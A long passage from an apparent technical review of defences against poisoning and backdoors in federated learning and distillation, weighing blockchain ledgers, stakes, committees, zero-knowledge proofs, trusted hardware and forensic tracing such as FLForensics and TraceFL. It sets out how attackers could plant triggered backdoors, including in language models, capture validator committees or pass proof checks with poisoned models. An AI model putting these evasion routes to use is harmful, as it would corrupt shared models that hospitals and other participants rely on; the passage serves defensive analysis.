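Wang, Guan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Secure and Robust Federated Distillation in Distributed Cloud* that the usual way of combining logits is vulnerable to malicious uploads. Their blockchain framework has three parts: a data preparation step before training that makes the clients' data more alike, a more robust aggregation method, and a strategy for choosing which clients serve on the committee and which do the other work. The aggregation method deals with poison, and the data preparation could help it indirectly because filters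 work much better when honest clients agree. The data preparation and aggregation would presumably work just as well without a blockchain.

*A Blockchain System for Clustered Federated Learning with Peer-to-Peer Knowledge Transfer* (Wu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) introduces FedChain and is more explicit about what the ledger leaves out. Clients fetch one another's models, run them on their own private examples and train partly to match the averaged predictions. The models are stored on the clients' machines, and the ledger holds only a client number, a model number and a hash of the model, which the receiver uses to check the file it gets.

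The hash shows whether an owner sent the same model they recorded, but not whether they poisoned it before recording it. Wu and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol, though they may be curious about each other's data. They leave backdoors and data poisoning to future work.

FedChain's rule for choosing teachers could even favour an attacker. A smart contract ranks the possible teachers $j$ for client $i$ by

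$$\text{similarity of their data} \times \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i(x),\, P_j(x)\big)$$

where the sum measures how much the two models' predictions differ on the client's own examples. Among honest clients this makes sense, because a teacher with similar data and different predictions probably has something new to offer. But each client computes the summary of its own data that the contract compares, and these summaries are on the ledger. An attacker could copy the victim's summary, send a model that gives very different answers, and rank near the top. The ledger would record every one of these choices accurately.

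### Krum Federated Chain

The most useful test of a ledger's own effect comes from a system that shares weights. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a blockchain can defend federated learning against poisoning, and compares several combinations of ledger and filter.

The design builds on an existing agreement method called Proof of Federated Learning, which replaces the puzzles of proof of work with a contest between models. The clients are split into pools, each run by a miner, a computer that maintains the ledger. Each pool trains its own model, and the miner whose model scores highest on a fixed set of labelled test data wins the round. The other miners check the score, and every client continues from the winning model.

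The experiments used 200 clients in three pools for EMNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and 100 clients in two pools for CIFAR-10. Malicious clients multiplied their updates so that a single update could replace the average. The table shows the backdoor's success rate in the last round, in percent. Without a backdoor, one would expect about 10%, since a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

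| Method | One attacker: EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | One attacker per pool: EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no ledger | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| Plain average, ordinary ledger | 99.9 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Contest between pools, ledger | 9.8 | 8.7 | 11.6 | 100 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Krum, no ledger | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
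| Krum and contest, ledger (KFC) | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

(In systems without pools, the last three columns have the same total number of attackers. For the contest on Fashion-MNIST, the paper also gives a figure of 99.8% instead of 81.9%.)

An ordinary ledger with proof of work or proof of stake had no effect on the backdoor. The contest stopped the backdoor unless every pool had an attacker. García-Márquez and colleagues therefore added Krum, the filter that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, inside each pool. Both this combination and Krum alone stopped the backdoor in every test.

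KFC kept slightly more accuracy than Krum alone. With an attacker in each pool, it scored 99.2% on EMNIST, 86.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 88.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5%, 85.0% and 88.3% for Krum. García-Márquez and colleagues conclude that KFC outperforms Krum, but the ledger is probably not the reason. KFC also uses labelled data to pick the best of two or three models, and a single server could do the same by splitting its clients into groups and keeping the model with the highest score.

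The label-flipping results are much noisier. With one attacker and a plain average, accuracy on EMNIST was 89.3% without a ledger and 10.0% with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it was 28.6% without a ledger and 68.7% with one. Both versions compute the average the same way, so these gaps probably come from unstable training and are weak evidence for or against ledgers.

The contest worked against a single attacker because the backdoor reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images. On Fashion-MNIST, a model with the backdoor scored 84.6% on these images and the contest's winner scored 89.6%, so the attacked pool usually lost. If a backdoor didn't reduce accuracy, the poisoned model would win about as often as a clean one. With three pools, it would win about one round in three, and every client would then continue from it.

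An attacker also doesn't need many clients to reach every pool. With three pools, three of the 200 clients are enough if the attacker can choose their pools. If the system assigns clients at random, ten malicious clients have about a 95% chance of reaching all three pools.

### Deposits and penalties

A ledger that handles money can make cheating expensive. *Defending against poisoning attacks in federated learning with blockchain* (2024), a paper from Imperial College London's repository, combines peer voting with a "reward-and-slash" mechanism. Participants deposit a stake, and a committee votes on the quality of their updates. Smart contracts then reward participants for good updates and take money from their stakes for bad ones. The paper reports that the system is robust against malicious clients both in theory and in experiments.

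Unlike a filter, a ledger can penalise a client by taking its stake, which may deter an attack before it happens. The strength of the deterrent depends on how reliably the voters detect poison. Suppose a successful attack is worth $1,000 and the voters catch one attack in ten. The stake then has to exceed $9,000 before attacking loses money on average. If the voters also wrongly condemn an honest client in 2% of rounds and take its whole stake, that client loses about $180 per round on average. A specialist hospital could expect to lose more, because its predictions look unusual.

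Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, applied stakes to a language model with 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 72B. Eight simulated government agencies, each with its own kind of data, trained small LoRA add-ons to the model. Validators, who also have to deposit stakes, scored each submission. If validator $j$ has stake $s_j$ and gives submission $i$ the score $r_{ji}$, the final score is the stake-weighted average

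$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, r_{ji}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

In the poisoning test, one of the eight clients spent 200 rounds trying to plant a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. Under three ordinary training methods with no defence, the attack success rate rose to nearly 90% within 40 rounds. With FLock, it stayed close to zero, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 85.8% to over 86.6%.

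That is an impressive result for such a large model, but the three ordinary methods had neither validators nor a ledger, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. Running the same validators on a normal server would separate their effects. Cheng and colleagues also credit the validators with identifying the malicious updates, but they don't explain how the validators recognised a backdoor when only the attacker knew the trigger.

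The paper's headline reduction of more than 68% in attack success concerns a different threat, in which users trick the finished model into answering harmful requests. The success rate fell from 38.3% for the original model to 12.1% in the best results after joint training. For two of the eight clients, it fell only to 19.5%, a reduction of about half. No client was malicious in that experiment.

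*GuardChain* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses more checks to protect a smaller language model, LLaMA2-7B. A node needs data certificates from at least half of the nodes before it can take part. Testers then apply each node's update to a copy of the shared model and report the effect, and a smart contract checks the combined model's score. The ledger stores the reports and the hashes of the updates.

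The contract accepts a new model if its score $x_{\text{new}}$ is close enough to the average of earlier scores:

$$|x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}| \le 2\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. This is a loose rule while a model is improving. If the scores so far are 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, the average is 0.44 and 2σ is about 0.057. A model that scores 0.39 passes, although it is worse than the first one. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged passes as well.

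One experiment used ten nodes and raised the malicious share from zero to 40%. A single malicious node lowered the unprotected system's BLEU score (which measures overlap with reference texts on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.2, and GuardChain avoided most of the damage. Another experiment kept the malicious share at 40% and used five, ten or 15 nodes, and GuardChain improved BLEU by no more than 0.0006. Both experiments appear to include the same case, ten nodes with four malicious, so it is hard to know which result to believe. GuardChain was compared only with a system that had no checks, so the ledger's contribution is again unknown.

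### Storage and delay

Shared predictions are small enough for a ledger when the task is simple classification. With 10,000 public inputs, ten classes and 4 bytes per number, one client's predictions take up

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 400 \text{ KB}$$

per round. Twenty clients produce 800 MB over 100 rounds. If each of them keeps a full copy of the ledger, the group stores 16 GB in total, which is affordable.

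For language models the numbers are very different. A million tokens of text, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per score give

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 128{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ GB}$$

per client per round. The usual limit for a block in Hyperledger Fabric, the software behind FedChain, is 64 MB, so a single upload would fill 4,000 blocks. It is also nearly as large as a full weight update for a model with 70 billion parameters, which Cheng and colleagues put at 280 GB.

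Clients can shrink the record by sharing less. If they send only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with 4 bytes for each token's number and 2 for its score, an upload is 120 MB. If they send only the text, the upload is about 4 MB.

The ledger's software can also make the data larger. *FedECPA* (Olapojoye, Salman and colleagues, 2025) uses smart contracts on Ethereum, an open blockchain that can't handle decimal numbers, so it stores every weight as a 256-bit integer. That takes 32 bytes per number instead of 4, which would turn 400 KB of predictions into 3.2 MB. Ethereum also charges a fee, called gas, for each operation. The filter in *FedECPA* requires sorted weights, but sorting them on Ethereum would have cost so much gas that this part of the defence ran outside the ledger, before the weights were uploaded.

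Most designs avoid these costs by putting only hashes on the ledger. A typical hash is 32 bytes, whether the file it represents is 400 KB or 256 GB. But a hash can only confirm that a file is unchanged, so somebody still has to keep the file. If the only copy is on the attacker's machine, the attacker can delete it, and the hash is then of little use to anyone investigating a fault later. To prevent this, the group would have to require each client to give copies of its predictions to others, who would then have to store them.

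Delays seem manageable in small groups. In FedChain, reaching agreement took about 110 milliseconds of computing plus 137 to 359 milliseconds of communication, depending on how busy the network was. Performance got noticeably worse above about 200 requests per second. In PBFT, participants exchange messages with one another, so communication grows with the square of the number of participants.

Checking the content of a contribution can take much longer than recording it. GuardChain's verification took about 5 seconds with 5 nodes, 50 seconds with 10 and 100 seconds with 15. Yuan and colleagues consider this negligible next to the days or months it takes to train a large model. For small devices that could otherwise finish a round in a few seconds, verification would take up most of the training time.

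### Records that everyone can read

On an open ledger, the worst case that Roux and colleagues tested becomes realistic, because an attacker can wait until the others have posted their predictions before sending its own. It can then calculate the honest average for LMA or copy the most damaging honest prediction for HIPS.

Olapojoye and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that share weights. To replace the average, an attacker needs to know the number of clients. A central server can keep this number secret, but a ledger reveals it through the number of entries. Poisoned models also stay on the ledger once the group has recorded them.

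FedECPA calculates the normal range of each weight across clients and excludes clients whose weights fall far outside it. In a simulation, ten of 100 clients multiplied their weights in only two of 100 rounds. With a plain average, final accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97% to about 93% when clients had similar data, and from 90% to 29% when each client had only two of the ten digits. With FedECPA, accuracy was 98% in the first case and 89% in the second. The training ran on a simulated central server, separately from the work on smart contracts, so these figures show that the filter works without a ledger.

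Clients can prevent last-minute copying by recording hashes of their predictions first and revealing the predictions later, as TPFed does with rankings. This is a good use of a ledger, because nobody can change the order of its entries afterwards. An attacker could still copy predictions from the previous round if the public inputs stayed the same, so the group should also use new inputs each round.

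Permanent records also raise privacy problems. A model's predictions can reveal information about its training data, and a client cannot withdraw its entry if people later find better ways to extract that information. FedChain's ledger also stores a summary of each client's data, which is meant to reflect what kind of data the client has. Even a ledger that contains only hashes shows which hospital took part in which task, and when.

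Short messages can be guessed from their hashes. If a client records a hash of its labels for ten images, each with ten possible classes, a computer can try all 10 billion combinations. Adding a secret random number to the labels before hashing prevents this.

A group like the one around Effiris, which relies on labels being untraceable, would find full openness hard to accept. Encrypting the predictions or storing only their hashes on the ledger would keep them private, but would prevent the other members from checking the average by recomputing it.

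### Control of the committee

When a committee decides which predictions to accept, an attacker can target the committee instead of the model. Suppose 30 of 100 participants are malicious, and in each round the system randomly chooses seven participants to vote on the contributions. A decision requires more than two thirds of the votes, which means at least five. The attackers have at least five seats in about 2.4% of rounds, so over 100 rounds they have a 91% chance of controlling the committee at least once. They can also block any decision when they have at least three seats, which happens in about 35% of rounds.

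A larger committee makes it much harder for the attackers to gain control. With 21 members and 15 votes needed, they would do so in fewer than one round in 5,000. However, PBFT would require about nine times as many messages, and more participants would have to spend time testing each contribution.

In FLock, a validator's influence depends on the size of its stake, so a rich attacker doesn't need many identities to gain a majority of the influence. FLock also pays validators more if their scores are close to the final score, which rewards agreement whether or not that score is correct.

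Suppose one dishonest validator holds 60% of the stake and gives a poisoned model 0.9, while two honest ones hold 20% each and give it 0.1. The final score is 0.58. The dishonest validator is 0.32 away from it and the honest ones are 0.48 away. FLock's formula makes each validator's share of the reward proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda_v \Delta}\, s^{\alpha_v}$$

where Δ is the distance from the final score and $s$ the stake. With $\lambda_v = 5$ and $\alpha_v = 1$ (values chosen for illustration), the dishonest validator gets 77% of the reward for judging that model, and the honest ones get less than 12% each. If the rewards add to the validators' stakes, its influence grows with every round.

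## Proving that predictions and aggregates were computed correctly

Clients that keep their predictions secret can't check the average by recomputing it. Cryptographic proofs can solve this problem by letting one party show that it did an agreed calculation correctly without revealing the inputs.

### Commitments, signatures and proofs

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and the sender can open the commitment later to show the value. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the sender can't open it to two different values, and hiding, so that nobody can tell which value it contains. A hospital could publish a commitment to its model's weights before each round. It would also sign the commitment, as clients sign ledger entries, so that others know who made it and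 that nobody has changed it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden values is true, such as "the weights in this commitment produce these predictions for these public images". *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme for federated learning with malicious clients, lists the usual requirements. An honest prover can convince the checker (completeness), a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false statement (soundness), and the checker learns nothing about the hidden values (zero knowledge).

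### Predictions from a committed model

Suppose each client commits to its model, signs its predictions and proves that the committed model produced them. The other clients then know that the predictions came from one fixed model, but not whether that model is good.

An attacker can edit a model's weights so that it gives false predictions, and every proof about the edited model will still be valid. In a typical image classifier, the final layer computes each class's logit from that class's own set of weights. If the attacker trains an accurate model and then multiplies the whole final layer by −100, the logits for the cat photo change from 5, 3 and −1 to −500, −300 and 100, and the model assigns almost all the probability to "truck". If the attacker instead swaps the weights for "ship" and "dog", the model consistently classifies ships as dogs, which is the kind of error that did the most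 damage in Roux and colleagues' tests.

If clients must commit to their models before the round's public inputs are announced, the proof prevents an attacker from inventing a separate false prediction for each image or, as HIPS does, copying other clients' predictions.

Clients can also prove how accurate their models are. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), they do this on a public dataset, and in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), the server uses proofs of performance to choose clients. Both of the edited models above would do badly on such a test, but a model with a backdoor would pass. A server that has the correct labels and can read the predictions doesn't need a proof, because it can count the mistakes itself.

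### SVAFD

The second claim to prove is that the server combined the predictions as agreed. In *ZkFL* (2025), where clients share weight updates instead of predictions, the server proves that it combined the updates correctly to the computers that maintain a ledger, so the clients don't have to check it themselves. Such a proof stops a server from dropping contributions or adding its own. It doesn't remove poisoned contributions from clients, because a correct average includes them.

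SVAFD, Wen and colleagues' protocol for federated distillation, therefore combines a proof with a filter:

1. Each client averages its model's logits for each class over its private data. It converts the averages into a code that is similar for similar averages, and sends the code to the other clients.
2. Each client becomes the leader of a group made up of the clients whose codes are most similar to its own. It can also be a member of other clients' groups.
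3. The group's members exchange encoded pieces of their predictions and combine the pieces they receive, using weights that the leader has disguised with random factors.
4. The server decodes the combined prediction and produces a proof. The leader removes the disguise and checks the proof.

The encoding lets the server learn a total without seeing the individual values. Suppose two clients give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The first hides its number as the value at x = 0 of a random line, 0.9 + 2x, and the second does the same with 0.5 − x. One helper receives the two lines' values at x = 1, which are 2.9 and −0.5, and adds them to get 2.4. Another helper adds the values at x = 2 and gets 3.4. The server draws the line through these two totals and finds 1.4 at x = 0, which is the sum of the two probabilities.

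SVAFD uses curves instead of lines, so that several colluding clients still learn nothing. If clients split their predictions into ten blocks and want protection against ten colluders, the server needs 20 results to decode the total, so up to 80 clients in a group of 100 could drop out.

### What SVAFD's filter contributes

Wen and colleagues simulated 100 clients with uneven data and three sizes of network, with 40% to 60% of the clients malicious. They tested eight poisoning attacks and four designs (class averages, FedMD, FedCache and DS-FL). SVAFD raised accuracy under every attack. The average gain ranged from 3% to 29% depending on the attack, and the largest single gain was 61%. With 60% malicious clients, most attack success rates on SVHN (the house-number photos) fell below 20% by the end of training. On Fashion-MNIST, they fell below 10% within 20 rounds for FedMD and DS-FL.

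The accuracy figures are the highest average reached at any point in training, so they would not show a later collapse. Still, filters rarely work when most clients are malicious. SVAFD's can because each client compares the others with itself, not with the majority. The drawback is that clients mostly learn from others with similar data, so an ordinary hospital would rarely choose the specialist.

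These gains come from the filter. The attackers in the tests were clients, and the proof does not affect which clients a leader selects. A trusted server using the same groups and weights would produce almost the same predictions, since the encoding changes them by only about one part in ten million.

The filter assumes that clients report their class averages honestly. Wen and colleagues also assume that clients honestly sign the pieces of their predictions, but the predictions themselves can be false. An attacker could lie by sending a clean model's averages along with false predictions. In designs that share a prediction for each public image, some attackers wouldn't need to lie about their averages. A PCFDLA attacker, for example, has an accurate model, so its true averages would look normal.

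### What SVAFD's proof contributes

The proof is meant to stop a malicious server from returning a false aggregate. Each member adds up all the numbers in its predictions to get a total $V_i$ and sends the server this total in a locked form. The server can combine the locked totals but can't read them. The leader then checks whether

$$\sum_{\text{all entries}} \bar{Y} = \sum_i w_i V_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of member $i$. The check is fast because it compares a single number, but many false aggregates have the same total as the true one. The random factors are supposed to prevent the server from finding one.

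Under the published formulas, this protection has a gap when clients share a prediction for each public image. The clients split the predictions into blocks of images, and the same random factors disguise every block, so a server could swap two blocks without knowing the factors. With 5,000 images in ten blocks, for example, the leader might receive the predictions for images 501 to 1,000 as the answers for images 1 to 500. The check would still pass because the total would be unchanged.

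Collusion widens the gap. Wen and colleagues claim that the server can't forge a proof even with clients' help. But every member of a group receives the disguised weights, which reveal the relative sizes of the random factors. A colluding member could pass these to the server, which could then raise one entry and lower another by a matching amount.

The proof is also poor evidence of who sent what. Members give their secret signing keys to the leader, who could use them to sign totals for predictions the members never sent. To trace a fault later, a group would need separate signatures made with keys that nobody shares.

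With 1,300 clients, the server finishes its work within 2 seconds, and each client needs only milliseconds. Checking a proof takes less than 10 milliseconds with 1,000 clients.

### zkBKD

*Securing blockchain-based distributed learning for heterogeneous clients through knowledge distillation* (Nkamdjin Njike, Hoang and Schulte, 2025) focuses on the clients' predictions instead of the server's aggregate. In its system, zkBKD, clients use a ledger to find others with high-performing models, check zero-knowledge proofs that the knowledge they receive is correct, and vote to exclude malicious clients.

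In tests on two standard datasets with four network designs, zkBKD raised the clients' average accuracy by 25.71% compared with training alone. This is a relative gain, so a client that scored 60% alone would reach about 75%. ResNet-2, a very small network, gained up to 103.35%, roughly doubling its accuracy. These gains show the value of learning from good teachers, because the comparison is with clients that didn't collaborate. To measure the value of the proofs, researchers would have to run the same system without them while some clients send false predictions.

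Nkamdjin Njike and colleagues conclude from their security analysis that zkBKD prevents poisoning, collusion and membership attacks (attempts to find out whether a particular example was in a client's training data). For poisoning, that conclusion is too strong if "correct" knowledge means knowledge that a model really produced. The votes and the search for good teachers would then have to detect bad models. Both can work against a client with low accuracy, but voters have little reason to exclude one with high accuracy and a backdoor they don't know about.

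### A valid proof from a backdoored model

Suppose a hospital's model recognises tumours as well as any other, but labels any scan as healthy if it has a small white square in the corner. The hospital commits to this model, runs it on the public scans, signs the predictions and attaches a proof that they came from the committed model. Every check succeeds because the hospital did what it claimed. The server then averages the predictions and proves that the average is correct. The other hospitals can still learn the backdoor from the averaged predictions.

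Wang and Zhao's malicious teachers could have supplied a valid proof with every prediction. Because the proofs are zero-knowledge, nobody else can inspect the weights, which makes the problem harder to detect.

### Proving how a model was trained

To rule out the white square, the hospital would have to prove how its model was produced. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training, which shows that a committed model is the result of running an agreed training algorithm on a committed dataset. Such a proof would expose the edited final layers described earlier, because no honest training run would produce them. But an attacker could still run the agreed algorithm on poisoned data.

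The group therefore also needs evidence about the data. In *Zkfhed*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use proofs to check that training data came from trusted organisations and that clients followed the agreed training procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of training to the origin of the data and to a policy about its use. This is an argument for traceability at the level of individual examples. If a laboratory signs each scan and label, the hospital can prove that it added nothing else.

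Even then, the laboratory may have signed a wrong label. A proof can show that a radiologist called a scan healthy, but not that the patient was healthy. Chaudhari and colleagues needed only 25 poisoned examples to bias a language model, and a trusted supplier could easily overlook that many.

Proofs of training are also slow to produce. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), an early system, VeriML, took 16.7 seconds to prove a calculation that normally takes 1.5 seconds for a small digit classifier. In later work summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, proving one training update of a network with 10 million parameters took about a minute. At that rate, a client that makes 1,000 updates per round would need almost 17 hours to prove them.

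*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a challenge of 512 tokens, far fewer than a complete training run involves, took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights took about another two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

### Proofs of predictions from large language models

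Proving what a finished model produced takes much less computation, and the time required has fallen quickly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's reported rate, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

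*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents, to prove that 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model were computed correctly. The proof is about 135 mebibytes and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a model's weights.

With Sable, proving still takes about 41 to 50 times as much computing as running the model, and with FlashProve it takes 72 to 94 times as much. At these speeds, a client proving its predictions on a million tokens of public text would need about 2.5 hours per round with FlashProve, which has to split the text into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens, or 6.3 hours and $16 with Sable. That may be practical for a few companies that run ten rounds, but not for phones. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 model took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

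These systems prove which tokens a model chose, but clients in federated distillation often share logits, so the proof would have to cover those as well. Clients' models also change in every round, and each new model needs a new commitment, which takes FlashProve about 39 minutes to make. That time is small when spread over roughly 16 million requests to a model that stays the same, but it would add about 16 hours over 25 rounds of training.

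Both systems also prove the computations of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can vary slightly between machines. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Clients would have to share the integer version's predictions to match the proof.

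### Checking only a sample

A faster method is to check randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds with zkLLM, an older system. With the paper's sampling method, committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a sample took 12.4 milliseconds.

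Sampling works best against large-scale cheating. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the predictions is false, $k$ random checks find at least one false prediction with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

Checking 300 randomly chosen predictions has a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a sampled proof for companies that sell access to a model, where the main worry is a provider that secretly uses a cheaper one. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens takes about 6.6 times as much computation. A backdoor may need false predictions only on the few public inputs that contain the trigger, so a limit that is adequate for catching a dishonest seller could be useless against poisoning.

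### Trusted hardware

Clients could avoid most of this overhead with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement identifying that program. The model can run in its normal form, and the same method can cover training as well as predictions. However, the other clients then have to trust the chip's maker, which Song points out means trusting the maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks.

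Trusted hardware is hard to rely on in federated distillation because the client who might attack also owns the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection its H100 offers. That exclusion matters more when each client keeps its own hardware and can open it up than when the hardware sits in a guarded data centre.

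noze also describes a scheme from Anthropic and Pattern Labs in which a server releases secret keys only to machines that started up with the expected software. A federation could do the same with the keys that clients use to sign their predictions, so that only machines running the agreed training program could contribute. The program would still train on whatever scans and labels the hospital gave it.

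## Tracing the source of harm and undoing it

Suppose several hospitals have trained models together for a year, with signed predictions and valid proofs in every round. A radiologist then notices that one hospital's model has labelled a scan with an obvious tumour as healthy, and that the scan has a small white square in the corner. The hospitals have a complete record of who sent what, and want to find out whose contributions taught the model to link the square with a healthy label and how to remove that link.

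Every hospital contributed to every round, so the record alone doesn't identify which one caused the bad answer. To find the source, someone has to measure how much each contribution helped to cause that answer.

### Leaving out one client at a time

The most direct test is to repeat the training without one client and see whether the model still gets the scan wrong. With 20 clients, this takes up to 20 training runs. If only one client is responsible, the group can leave out half of the remaining suspects each time and find it in at most five runs.

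This test can miss every attacker if there are several. Suppose 16 clients are honest and four are malicious, and the honest average puts the right class ten points ahead of the attackers' class. By the earlier formula, the attackers need to make up just over 9% of the clients to change the label. Removing any one attacker leaves three among 19 clients, or about 16%, so the label stays wrong and the test identifies none of them. To correct the label, the group would have to remove at least three attackers together.

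### FLForensics

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, avoid retraining by scoring contributions that the server has already stored. Their method, FLForensics, is for systems that share weight updates:

1. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates at intervals, by default every tenth round.
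2. When someone reports a bad output, the server calculates how much each saved update pushed the model towards it, and adds up the results for each client.
3. It repeats the calculation for a harmless input, such as random noise, with the same wrong label.
4. It sorts the clients into clusters by their two scores. It then accuses those that pushed towards the wrong label on the bad input but comparatively little on the harmless one.

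The score for client $i$ is

$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

where $x$ is the bad input, $y$ the wrong label, $\ell$ the loss, $w_t$ the shared model in round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ the client's update and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. The score is high if the client's updates lowered the loss for the wrong answer, which means they made that answer more likely.

The harmless input protects honest clients with specialised data. For example, a hospital with many healthy patients pushes the model towards "healthy" on any scan, so its first score can be as high as an attacker's. In a CIFAR-10 test with 80 honest clients, the method wrongly flagged ten of them when it used only the first score, and none when it used both.

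In the main tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious. FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly across five datasets and three attacks. In the worst case, it misclassified one of eight malicious clients and one of 32 honest ones. Four robust aggregation rules failed to stop a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, which still had success rates of 64% to 95%, but FLForensics classified at least 97% of the clients correctly in these tests.

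The server needed 15 gigabytes to store 150 rounds from 100 clients. With only ten stored rounds, accuracy was still 97%.

FLForensics assumes an honest server. It needs an example of the attack's effect, so it doesn't work on untargeted poisoning, where no particular input reveals the attack. Jia and colleagues also set the minimum cluster size to seven clients, so the clustering step would need changes for a consortium of seven companies with one dishonest member.

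### TraceFL

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) divides responsibility for a single prediction among the clients. This is possible because the server averages the clients' weights. Suppose a neuron receives the input 2, and two clients that count equally in the average have the weights 3 and 1 for it. The shared model's weight is 2 and the neuron's output is 4, of which the first client contributes 3 and the second 1. TraceFL calculates these shares for every active neuron, multiplies each by the neuron's effect on the prediction, and adds up the results for each client.

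In one set of tests, one of ten clients had trained on data with a flipped label, and TraceFL identified that client 99% of the time. FedDebug, an older method, was right 32% of the time on the image tasks. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds on average.

TraceFL again scored 99% in another set of tests, where the shared model's predictions were correct. But its answer counted as right if the client it ranked highest had any training examples with the predicted label, and several clients may have had some.

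TraceFL examines only the client models from one round. If an attacker last took part 30 rounds earlier, its model isn't among them, although the damage may still be in the shared model. The clients' scores also always add up to 1, so one client gets the highest score even if none is at fault.

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models by scoring each generated token and adding up the scores over the whole answer. It reports average accuracy of 98.6%, and more than 92% with 55 clients. The tests used planted triggers that produced a fixed, unusual response. Slightly slanted advice would probably be harder to trace, because many clients' data could have contributed to it.

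### When the record contains only predictions

Both methods need the clients' weights, which the server in federated distillation usually doesn't have. TraceFL's main step has no equivalent there, because the clients may have different architectures and nobody averages their models.

FLForensics looks easier to adapt. With cross-entropy, the gradient from training on an average of $N$ predictions is the average of the gradients from training on each one:

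$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \mathcal{L}(Y_i)$$

A hospital could therefore calculate how much each client's predictions pushed its model towards the bad answer. It would need saved copies of its own model and every client's separate predictions from the same rounds. It should also score its own private data, since the fault may have started there. This follows from the formulas, but neither paper tests it.

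The adaptation would also have limits. In FedMD, clients download only the average, so either the server would have to release the separate predictions or the hospital would have to hand over its saved models. If the server used a geometric median, the gradient would be harder to divide among the clients. Like the filters, the scores wouldn't distinguish an honest prediction from a HIPS attacker's copy of it.

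### How distillation blurs the trail

A bigger problem is that honest clients soon send the false answer themselves, as in the earlier spread model. With 10% attackers and full weight on shared predictions, honest clients supply about 85% of the total probability given to the false answer in round 11. The attackers still stand out because they each give it a probability of 100%, but they could then start copying the group average. The false answer would survive, and attackers and victims would look the same in the latest records.

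In a peer-to-peer network, a victim's log may lead only to another victim. The investigator then has to work back one client at a time, and a single client that has left or kept no log can stop the trace.

Distillation can also make it harder to trace a model back to individual training examples. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, trained image generators (the teachers) on half of a dataset, then trained faster students only on the teachers' images. Existing detectors can often identify whether a particular photo was in a generator's training data, for example by checking whether the generator reconstructs it unusually well. Three such detectors worked on the teachers but did little better than guessing on the students.

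Comparing whole collections still worked because, as a group, the students' images were closer to the teacher's training data than to similar photos the teacher had never seen. A test based on this difference was almost 100% accurate when all the suspect photos came from the training data, and about 92% accurate when only 30% did. With just 600 suspect photos and 1,200 for comparison, accuracy was 83%.

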